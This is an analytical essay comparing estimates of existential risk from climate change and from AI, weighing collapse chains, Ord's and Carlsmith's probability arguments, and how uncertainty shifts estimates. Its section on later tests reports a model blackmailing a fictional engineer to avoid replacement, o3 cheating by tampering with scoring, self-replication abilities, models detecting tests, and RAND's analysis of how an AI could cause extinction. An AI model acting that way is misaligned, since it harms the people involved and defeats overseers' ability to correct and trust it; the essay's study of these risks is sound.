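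Burgess and his colleagues then asked whether a more plausible path could cause a catastrophe. On the successor to RCP 4.5, the IPCC considers warming of 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100 very likely, and economists' estimates of the damage range from about 2 to 15 percent of world output. Even in the most pessimistic of the standard economic scenarios, income per person more than doubles in most countries by 2100. Someone whose income doubled and then fell by 15 percent because of climate damage would still have 1.7 times today's income. Burgess and his colleagues also warned that exaggerated fears can do harm. Forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

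In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues rejected the economic argument, saying that models of likely damage have well-known flaws and that climate policy is better understood as insurance against the worst outcomes. They have a point. Such models generally leave out the chains of failure that would produce a collapse, so a modest damage estimate from one is poor evidence that collapse won't happen.

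They also accused Burgess and his colleagues of confusing catastrophic scenarios with hot ones. A fragile society might break down at a level of warming that a sturdier one could manage. They named five things that the overall risk depends on: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each had a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the five were independent, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere among them would be

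1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percent.

This calculation is weaker than it looks, even as an illustration. It treats failure in any one of the five as enough for catastrophe, but high emissions can't cause a catastrophe unless the planet warms and people fail to cope. If all five had to fail, the same invented inputs would give a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The authors add that the five are not really independent, as though this made the result conservative. But if each has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can't be more than 5 percent. If failures tend to occur together, that chance falls towards 1 percent, though the catastrophes that do happen may be worse.

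The 5 percent figure is also for catastrophe. *Climate Endgame* defines a global catastrophe as the loss of at least a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Losing a quarter would leave about 6 billion people alive.

### From warming to collapse

Simon Beard and colleagues described one possible mechanism in 2021 and named it the "Global Death Spiral". According to the summary in *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse* (Steel, Phillips and colleagues, 2024), damage to ecosystems causes food shortages, which lead to conflict and state failure, and this disorder hampers efforts to cut emissions and adapt. Richards, Lupton and Allwood, in *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, drew a causal loop diagram of similar links between climate change, hunger and collapse.

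A diagram like this shows what affects what, but a closed loop in it produces runaway damage only if each round of damage causes another at least as large. If each round causes another half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds twice the original shock. For the world as a whole, nobody has measured how large each round is relative to the one before.

The ratio would also vary with the state of the world. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, argue that a cooperative, fairly equal world with good technology could manage 3 °C of warming, while a divided world mass-producing autonomous weapons might suffer a catastrophe at the same temperature. They therefore think it misguided to ask whether climate change is an existential risk, and prefer to ask how much it adds to the total risk. This is a better question, but it makes a disaster harder to attribute entirely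 to climate change, since the weapons and divisions would have contributed too.

Steel and his co-authors want to study collapse while it is happening. They define collapse as a hard-to-reverse loss of a society's capacity to meet basic needs such as food, housing and physical security. They expect a climate-driven collapse to take a long time, because societies will spend heavily to prevent one. The Western Roman Empire is usually said to have taken more than two centuries to fall.

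In their account, diminishing returns on adaptation drive collapse. A two-metre seawall needs a broader base than a one-metre wall, and therefore more than twice the material. It also encourages people to settle behind it, so a breach would do more harm. If the cost of protection grows faster than a society's wealth, the society eventually can't afford to build higher. Similarly, when harvests fail and food prices jump, governments come under pressure to ban exports, which raises prices elsewhere and leads more governments to do the same.

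Tuvalu is a Pacific state of about 11,000 people whose land lies on average 1.83 metres above the sea. Its islands may become uninhabitable, but if other countries cooperated, its people could move and might even keep a government in exile. In a worldwide collapse, there might be no functioning country to take people in. But a collapse that took a century or more would at least give people time to change course.

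Richards, Gauch and Allwood (2023) ran the most detailed simulation of mass death in *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality*. In their simulation, 5 to 6 billion people starved to death at 8 to 12 °C of warming. They took crop projections for the highest emissions path, sped them up to imitate runaway warming, and compared the food energy each country could obtain with what its people would need.

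Some of the simulation's simplifications make its death toll too low. Speeding up the projections also sped up the farming improvements they included, and the model counts only calories, ignoring protein and vitamins. Other simplifications make the toll too high, because the model holds cropland fixed and omits fish and livestock. One forum reviewer guessed that the simulation overestimated deaths by more than a factor of ten. Another commenter objected more fundamentally that, according to mainstream climate science, 8 °C of warming by 2100 is essentially impossible. The simulation is informative about what such heat might do, but it gives no reason to expect that much warming.

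*Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, gives a bleaker economic figure than any Burgess and his colleagues cited. It applies the methods of professional risk managers to the natural systems that support human life. According to PreventionWeb's summary, without immediate action the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090, and mass deaths, displacement and conflict would become more likely. The report grades risks on a matrix of impact and likelihood, which, according to illuminem, has definitions for lost output, human deaths, climate, nature and society.

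The grid helps a government decide what to deal with first, but its grades depend on the judgement of the people who fill it in, and "could lose half" is not a probability. The report also isn't wholly independent support for *Climate Endgame*, because Timothy Lenton co-wrote both. Even so, a 50 percent loss is more than three times the top of the range that Burgess and his colleagues quoted, and if it happened within twenty years it might well bring down governments. But if incomes had doubled beforehand, average income would fall back to about today's level.

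### From collapse to extinction

Evidence on the second link, from collapse to extinction, is much thinner. *Reply to Kelman*, by Kemp, Xu and colleagues, acknowledges that few of the traditions relevant to extreme climate risk consider human extinction as an outcome.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviewed the possible causes and took combinations of them seriously. A disaster that cut off power and food supplies would quickly make cities uninhabitable, and a world recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid. But they call total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats together. The threats would have to kill almost everyone, across all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

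The worst known and imagined disasters support the view that some people would survive a climate-driven collapse. By one estimate, epidemics killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, but the survivors' descendants are alive today. People who link climate change to nuclear war often point to India and Pakistan, neighbours that share rivers and suffer extreme heat. One team of modellers estimated that a nuclear war between them could kill more than 2 billion people worldwide, and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion, which would still leave billions alive. Another team expects less soot and milder effects.

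Permanent collapse is easier to imagine than extinction. Steel and his colleagues cite the economist John Gowdy, who predicts that industrial civilisation will end and people will return to hunting and gathering within 200 years. This would be an existential catastrophe unless they later recovered. Latent risk matters most here, because survivors would have to rebuild in a hotter and less predictable climate than the one in which farming began.

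The long survival of the genus *Homo* provides a rough check on how likely the survivors would be to die out. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to calculate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any one year. If small groups of survivors faced the same annual risk, their chance of dying out within a thousand years would be less than about 1 in 870. The comparison may be too favourable, because early humans did not have to contend with the weapons and pathogens that a modern civilisation might leave behind, or with the warming that caused its collapse.

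### Multiplying the two links

The risk by the indirect route is a product:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(climate-driven collapse) × P(extinction or permanent loss, given that collapse)

Nobody has good values for either term. The inputs below are invented, and cover a wide range of opinion.

| Chance that warming causes a global collapse | 0.1% of collapses are final | 1% are final | 10% are final |
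|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |

A tenfold change in either the chance of collapse or the chance that a collapse ends in extinction changes the answer tenfold. The second matters more because reasonable estimates of it vary more, a hundredfold in this table against twentyfold for the first. It also has more room to rise. Someone who puts the chance of collapse at 20 percent can raise it at most fivefold, while someone who thinks 0.1 percent of collapses end in extinction could be too low by a factor of hundreds. Yet nearly all the research on the indirect route, from maize yields to seawalls, concerns the chance of collapse.

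For climate risk to match Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI, a person who gives climate-driven collapse a 20 percent chance would have to believe that half of such collapses end in extinction. If collapse were certain, one in ten would still have to end that way. But several values in the table exceed Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change, and none of them requires absurd inputs. Halstead's best guess for indirect risk, 1 in 100,000, appears only where the table's inputs are most optimistic.

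In its profile of climate change, 80,000 Hours supposed a direct extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000, guessed that the contribution to other existential risks was at most ten times larger, and arrived at about 1 in 1,000. A forum critic objected that the indirect risk doesn't depend on the direct one. The critic is right, because whether heat alone could kill everyone doesn't affect the chance that a drought leads to war or that survivors rebuild.

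A sounder method is to compare each of the other risks with and without climate change. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, so if warming made that 10 percent more likely, it would add about 1 in 10,000 to the total risk. If warming made every other risk in his table 1 percent more likely, it would add about 1 in 600, which is more than his estimate for climate change. But 60 percent of that addition would come from his AI estimate, which critics of the ranking consider inflated. They can't consistently use that estimate to raise the climate risk and then reject it when comparing climate with AI.

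People disagree about whether warming makes the other risks more likely at all. One forum commenter argued that the main causes of war between great powers are shifts in relative power, promises to defend contested territories such as Taiwan, and false alarms about nuclear attack, none of which depends much on the climate. Others replied that heat and crop failure in South Asia could drive migration and raise tension between nuclear-armed neighbours, and that governments overwhelmed by disasters and arguing over compensation would be worse at controlling dangerous technology. This is plausible, but a sceptic pointed out that anything that weakens governments, including bad economic policy, has the same effect.

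### The same allowance for AI

AI has indirect effects too. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list two routes from AI to global catastrophe besides loss of control over a very capable system. People could use AI to wage more destructive war, or it could advance dangerous science, such as pathogen design, faster than anyone can govern it. Ord's 1 in 10 covers only unaligned AI, so an engineered pandemic planned with a chatbot's help would belong in his pandemic row. Anyone who adds indirect effects to the climate estimate should therefore add AI's as well, including slower harms such as a gradual loss of human influence over institutions.

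One defender of the usual ranking argued that hazards with larger direct effects probably have larger indirect ones. That claim has no better support than the factor of ten in the 80,000 Hours estimate. AI could also reduce some of the other risks, for instance by speeding up vaccine development, and nobody knows the net effect.

The second link, from collapse to extinction, applies to these routes too. A war that AI helped to start would leave survivors just as a war over water would, so the same doubts about whether collapse is final would reduce AI's indirect contribution to extinction risk. But a hostile AI that had already taken control might hunt down survivors, unlike a famine. Ord's estimate of AI risk includes any permanent loss of control, so it doesn't depend on the second link, but an estimate of extinction alone would.

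## What the AI estimates rest on

There is no record of AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so analysts divide the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. Climate estimates are made the same way, but scientists can measure the first steps, from emissions to warming. When Ord published his table, nearly every step in the AI estimates was a matter of judgement. Experiments have since begun to test a few of them.

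### Ord's two steps

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he reached his 1 in 10 estimate by multiplying a 50 percent chance of AI surpassing humanity this century by a 20 percent chance of humanity then losing control. The 50 percent has some outside support. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, a magazine article drawn from his book, Ord starts from a 2016 survey in which leading AI researchers gave, on average, an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. But when the surveyors asked some of the researchers about whole occupations instead of tasks, the date moved to 2138.

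The 20 percent has much less support. Ord reasoned that humans control the fate of orangutans because humans have superior cognitive abilities, so a more capable agent could displace humans in the same way. He added that the people trying to give AI systems human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. He thought any starting probability between 5 and 95 percent was reasonable, and rejected the view that a radical claim should start near zero until someone proves it. Multiplying that range by the 50 percent gives a total between 2.5 and 47.5 percent. A sceptic who accepted the 50 percent would have to put the chance of losing control at 0.2 percent to bring the AI figure down to Ord's climate figure of 1 in 1,000.

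Ord also said that an estimate of 2 percent would not be very different from his own, since it takes little evidence to shift such an uncertain number by a factor of five. The evidence therefore constrains his estimate only loosely, but his ranking would hold even at 2 percent, which is still twenty times his climate estimate.

In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. A median of 2038 is a stronger claim than an even chance within a century. If the chance by 2120 is now 80 percent, for example, and the chance of losing control is still 20 percent, their product rises to 16 percent. Anyone who accepts the new date but keeps the old total has to explain why the chance of losing control has fallen.

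### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, derives its estimate in much more detail. Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

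| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
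| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent, without publishing new values for the premises in the report. Faster progress in AI can't fully explain the change, because certainty about the first two premises would have raised the product of the probabilities only to 9.9 percent. He must also have become more worried about at least one of the other premises.

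Carlsmith had the most trouble with the third premise. He expected perfect alignment to be very hard, but a system only needs to behave acceptably in the situations it meets. Ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and companies have reason to fear lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. But competition could tempt them to deploy a system they had doubts about, or the system could pretend to be safer than it was. He considered such deception possible, but only under fairly specific conditions, since the system would have to care about being deployed and avoid detection.

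Assuming the systems can be built, Carlsmith's remaining premises give a risk of about 8 percent, compared with Ord's 20 percent. The two estimates are not independent, because Carlsmith builds on Ord's work. Carlsmith also admits that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. He has a general sense, too, that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities.

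None of the six premises says that anyone dies. Like Ord, Carlsmith is estimating the chance that humanity permanently loses control.

### How the number of steps affects the answer

A long chain of premises can have a low combined probability even when each premise is likely. Five steps at 80 percent each give only 33 percent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each roughly even odds, and arrived at about 2 percent. *The multiple stage fallacy*, a forum post that sets out an argument by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses this forecast to illustrate the common mistake of estimating later stages without updating on the earlier ones having happened. If Trump kept winning until March, he would be a stronger candidate than he had seemed to Silver in 2015.

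The error can be large. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are hard to control. If they are, three later premises each have an 80 percent chance of being true, and if they aren't, each has a 10 percent chance. The average for each premise is 45 percent, and someone who simply multiplied the averages would get 9 percent. But the premises tend to be true together, and the correct answer is

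½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.26

or nearly three times as much.

A forum analysis of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report suggests that a general outlook of this kind influences the estimates. Of the fifteen correlations between the reviewers' answers to different premises, thirteen were positive. The author calculated that a result this lopsided would occur by chance only 0.4 percent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the fifteen correlations come from the same six sets of answers and so are not independent. Consistency across a reviewer's answers also doesn't prove that the reviewer made the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

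Carlsmith listed this problem among the possible biases in his method, along with a general reluctance to give any premise a very high probability, and reworked the argument with fewer premises as a check. He also pointed out that the conclusion could be true even if some premises were false, so multiplying the premises' probabilities gives a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. But he warned that estimating the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to happen.

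People can also overestimate an outcome by listing many routes to it and giving each too high a probability, as TFD notes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Ten independent routes at 2 percent each give a combined probability of about 18 percent. If the correct figure for each is 0.2 percent, the combined probability is only about 2 percent. TFD observes that people seldom do this calculation. More often they just say that the case for a risk is "disjunctive", which leaves listeners thinking the risk is higher than it is. Arguments for both AI takeover and climate collapse can go wrong in this way.

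One exchange on a forum shows how much the choice of steps matters. A critic of Ord gave even odds that AI surpassing humans would arrive within a century, and a 10 percent chance to each of three further steps: the AI gains enough power to take over, it has a reason to, and it keeps control permanently. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is half Ord's estimate for climate change but fifty times Halstead's best guess for it.

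A commenter put different numbers into the same four steps and got about 1 percent. He then dropped the assumption that a single AI would have to overpower everyone else, because he expected many capable systems to exist at once. He thought that if a large fraction of them had a motive to take power, they could almost certainly do it together. Changing the scenario in this way raised his answer to 8 percent, without any new evidence.

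### The evidence in 2023

Analysts would have to speculate less if they had better evidence about the individual steps. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, Hadshar examined the evidence on whether AI systems would acquire the wrong goals and seek power to achieve them, and found it "concerning but inconclusive".

Her strongest evidence was for specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers asked for but not what they wanted. OpenAI once trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle one spot, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Researchers had collected more than 70 such examples. Some had done harm outside the laboratory, though none had been catastrophic. One healthcare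 algorithm used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients.

Hadshar found weaker evidence for goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it afterwards. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent kept going to that corner, because nothing in its training had distinguished finding the cheese from reaching the corner. All her examples came from demonstrations, and researchers could see only what a system did, so they could not be sure that it had a goal at all.

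The theory behind power-seeking was much stronger than the observations. An agent with almost any goal can pursue it better if it has resources and nobody switches it off. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in a standard mathematical model of decision-making, most possible goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. But a proof about optimal agents may have little bearing on the imperfect ones that companies train. One forum commenter compared this kind of argument to opposing larger bombs because a large enough one would collapse into a black hole. Hadshar knew of no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world.

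She interviewed six AI researchers, who all worked on existential risk, and chose not to interview sceptics. Several said that experiments accounted for only a small part of their concern. So in 2023, even some of the people most worried about AI relied mainly on arguments, as critics of the ranking say.

Hadshar suggested that power-seeking might appear only in more capable systems that pursued goals more consistently. This would explain why the evidence was weak, but it also meant that the lack of evidence did not count against the hypothesis. Later models provided a test of the suggestion.

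### What later tests found

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests, reports an experiment in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails indicating that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs it tried to blackmail the engineer, even though the emails said the new system had the same values. Anthropic had deliberately left the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it usually used milder methods, such as pleading with decision-makers.

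Aengus Lynch and colleagues extended the test to sixteen models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), and models from every developer sometimes behaved similarly. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, and one placed in an obviously dramatic story may act out the plot.

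METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found specification gaming in more ordinary work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, usually by interfering with the scoring instead of solving the problem. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs. The difference may be because the model could see how the research tasks were scored. When METR asked o3 whether this kind of cheating was what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. So the cheating was not due to a misunderstanding of the request, which could have explained many of the older cases.

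*RepliBench* (2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models had the skills to copy themselves and keep running without permission. The best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, but on only 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The researchers judged that the models of that time posed no credible threat of copying themselves, because they still failed at essential parts of the process, but that they were improving quickly. The study tested only ability and provided no evidence that a model would try to escape.

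Training can reduce some misbehaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests for deception, trained o3 to avoid secretly breaking rules, and the rate of such actions across their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the training also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which accounted for part of the improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by Bengio, described a wider problem in which models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

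People have also deliberately used AI to do serious harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Because humans chose the targets, the incident supports worries about misuse and about what AI can do, but provides little evidence about whether AI systems will form harmful aims of their own.

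Developers can learn a lot from the reasoning that current models write out before they act. Ord told Wiblin that he considers this an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety, and that research that makes the reasoning unreadable to improve performance could be among the most harmful ever done. He also thinks models are optimised to give answers that users find convincing, and that they may be getting better at avoiding detectable mistakes without becoming more accurate. If so, specification gaming occurs in the everyday use of these models.

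### From misbehaviour to extinction

Evidence of climate harm is weak evidence of extinction because people would expect the same harm whether or not climate change leads to extinction. The same test applies to AI. Suppose that a result like Anthropic's was 95 percent likely if AI will cause an existential catastrophe. If it won't, the result might still have been 50 percent likely, since models learn from human writing, which has many cornered characters who use a secret to save themselves. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, which would raise Ord's odds of catastrophe from 1:9 to about 1:5. For the forum critic who started at 1 in 2,000, the odds would still be below 1:1,000, and reaching Ord's original estimate would take a ratio of more than 200.

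The 50 percent figure is invented, but there is reason to think the ratio is higher than for heat deaths. People already knew that heat kills, whereas in 2021 Carlsmith was unsure how often AI systems would deceive people, and the experiments partly answered that question. More experiments of the same kind will add less, just as another study of heat deaths adds little.

The tests support some of Carlsmith's premises much better than others. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the 20 percent chance he gave to there being little reason to build such systems looks too high. The blackmail experiment also showed a basic form of strategic awareness, because the model used the engineer's secret to try to prevent its own replacement. The misbehaviour occurred in models that companies had already trained to be safe and considered fit to sell. This gives the third premise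 some support but doesn't prove it, because that premise compares how hard it is to build safe and unsafe systems of far greater ability.

The remaining premises rest mostly on argument. No AI system has caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and a test in which a model blackmails one fictional engineer can't show whether people would fail to stop a much more capable system. Suppose recent evidence persuades someone to raise the first three premises to 90, 95 and 60 percent and leave the rest unchanged, which brings the total to about 13 percent. If that person instead puts the chance of misbehaviour growing into permanent control at 4 percent rather than 40, the total falls to 1.3 percent. Experiments give very little help in choosing between 4 and 40 percent.

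An estimate of extinction risk also depends on whether an AI system that had taken control would leave people alive. It might do so because, as Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, humans might be the most interesting thing available to it.

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined this premise in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They considered three ways an AI might kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate change. They found that each would be extremely difficult because humans are so numerous, adaptable and dispersed. They thought that even the use of every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000, whom the AI would have to find. In the climate scenario, the AI would manufacture huge quantities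 of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, until nowhere habitable was left. Carbon dioxide from fuel is very unlikely to do this, but someone trying to make the planet uninhabitable could use the stronger gases instead.

According to the RAND study, an AI would also have to aim at extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep itself running after human society had collapsed. The tests of 2025 bear on deception and, to some extent, on the ability to operate without permission. They don't support the idea that an AI would aim at extinction, and an AI that depended on human-run power stations and chip factories would have a strong reason not to. The study could not rule out extinction and gave no probability for it, but it found that most ways of causing it would take long enough for people to notice and respond.

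RAND's work is a good reason to put the chance of extinction from AI well below Ord's 1 in 10. If one takeover in twenty killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 200. The climate figure would also shrink if it counted only extinction.

### Intelligence, power and limits to growth

The forum critic who arrived at 1 in 2,000 gave reasons for each of the low numbers. The critic argued that human power has grown enormously over the past 10,000 years because of cooperation and accumulated knowledge, while human intelligence has hardly changed. Ord had cited Hitler and Stalin as individuals who gained control of a large share of the world's military power. The critic replied that neither was among the finest minds of his generation, and that both took over existing governments by inspiring loyalty and fear, which might be hard for a machine without a body.

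A commenter answered that an AI could deal with people through a screen, as most office workers did during the pandemic, and that the argument doesn't depend on the word "intelligence", because future AI systems might exceed humans in whatever ability lets an agent dominate others. This answers the objection in principle but makes the risk harder to estimate, because progress in mathematics or programming is then weaker evidence of progress in the ability that matters. By 2026 Ord had accepted part of the critic's point. He told Wiblin that a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who would still need between six months and twenty years of experience to do various senior jobs well.

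The critic also objected that Ord assumed AI systems would try to maximise some reward. People often settle for an outcome that is good enough, or act out of habit, and an AI might do the same. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would worry much less about systems that only answered questions and that nobody could or would turn into agents. That possibility is less reassuring now that companies are deliberately building agents. The models in the recent tests did not have to be perfect maximisers to cheat or blackmail, but seizing and keeping control of the world may require a more persistent pursuit of one goal.

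The critic argued that a superintelligent ruler might change its values over time, as human societies have, so a bad outcome need not be permanent. The commenter put the chance of that happening below 1 percent. That is very confident for a claim about minds nobody has built, but the critic's 90 percent chance that any takeover would be temporary or fairly harmless seems even harder to defend. If the commenter is right about this step, the critic's overall estimate rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 200.

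In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad questions whether AI capability can grow as fast as some of these scenarios require. The hypothesis is that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass humans. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. For example, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips has taken ever more researchers. A process with many parts also tends to speed up only as fast as its slowest part, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains at tasks such as chess. He concludes that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim without evidence to match.

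This is a strong objection to scenarios in which one system leaps ahead within days or weeks. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's argument, because he deliberately avoids relying on self-improvement or an extremely rapid rise in ability. Many systems could pass human level gradually and still be hard to control. Ord now accepts much of Thorstad's conclusion. He told Wiblin that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and his median of 2038 for systems capable of taking over the world already allows for that.

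## How doubt about an estimate changes the estimate

Halstead's climate figure and Ord's AI figure both depend on arguments that could be wrong. Critics of the ranking think this doubt should lower the AI figure, because so little evidence supports it. Defenders reply that the risk could also be higher than estimated, since a weak argument may leave out ways for things to go badly. Which side is right depends on how high the original estimate was.

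### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation of risk gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Anyone who wants the probability itself has to add the case in which it isn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

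Suppose a report gives the risk of some disaster as one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on the arithmetic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist had put the chance that the machine would create a planet-destroying black hole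 at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure their reasoning is correct.

Someone might be 99 percent confident in an analysis that puts the risk from climate change at 1 in 100,000, which was Halstead's best guess for indirect routes, but think the risk is 1 in 20 if the analysis is badly wrong.

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00051

The answer is about 1 in 2,000, some fifty times the figure from the favoured analysis, but the invented 1 in 20 accounts for 98 percent of it. A flaw in a reassuring argument removes the reassurance without showing that the danger is large. The 1 in 20 should therefore be replaced with the probability the person would have given without the argument. If that is 1 in 1,000, the total falls to about 1 in 50,000.

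A second argument makes a conclusion more reliable if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The case against a runaway greenhouse effect is strong partly because it rests on both climate models and the survival of life through much hotter periods. The claim that societies would survive a chain of wars and famines has no comparable support.

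The formula can also count the same doubt twice. Ord's figures are credences, so they should already allow for the chance that his reasoning is wrong, and so should Halstead's best guess. Readers should adjust these estimates further only if they trust the reasoning behind them less than Ord and Halstead do.

### Which way doubt moves an estimate

Rearranging the formula shows how far doubt moves an estimate:

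change = P(flawed) × [P(catastrophe if flawed) − P(catastrophe if sound)]

Doubt about an argument moves the estimate it supports toward the estimate one would make without it, which may be higher or lower. Suppose an argument implies a 90 percent chance of AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks the argument is 60 percent likely to be sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 5 percent, should settle on 56 percent. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt can move an estimate in either direction, and they emphasise increases only because their paper deals with very low estimates.

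Doubt therefore often narrows the gap between the two risks, because the published climate figures are low and many of the AI figures are high. It doesn't favour either hazard as such, and someone who started with a very low AI figure would have to raise it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Ord's 1 in 10 for AI rests on a sound argument, and would otherwise put the risk at 1 in 100. Their AI figure falls to 7.3 percent. If they also accept the 1 in 2,000 for climate change, the AI risk is about 140 times the climate risk rather than 10,000 times.

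Ranking hazards by their estimated risk creates a further bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If ten hazards each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the chance that at least one is too high is 1,023 in 1,024. The top-ranked hazard will therefore almost certainly have an estimated risk of 1 in 100, ten times its true risk. Hazards whose estimates have large errors are the most likely to reach the top this way, so the bias is a bigger worry for AI than for asteroids. An analyst can correct for it by moving the most uncertain estimates towards a typical value, but nobody knows the typical extinction risk of a hazard or the usual size of the errors.

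### Mean and median

Someone who can't decide among several views of AI has to combine them. The inputs below are invented.

| Credence in the view | Risk of catastrophe on that view | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.01% | 0.0055% |
| 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% |

The contributions add up to about 4.3 percent. The median is 0.01 percent, because more than half of the credence is on the most sceptical view. This person thinks the sceptics are probably right, but should still act on a risk estimate more than 400 times theirs. Similarly, if one of five identical-looking mushrooms is deadly and the other four are harmless, the median mushroom is safe, but people who knew this would refuse to eat any of them because each has a one-in-five chance of being the deadly one.

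In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when estimates range over several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, but he prefers to stress that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. Such a statement can be true but still a poor guide to action. In the table, there is an 80 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent or less, but nearly all the expected harm comes from the remaining 20 percent.

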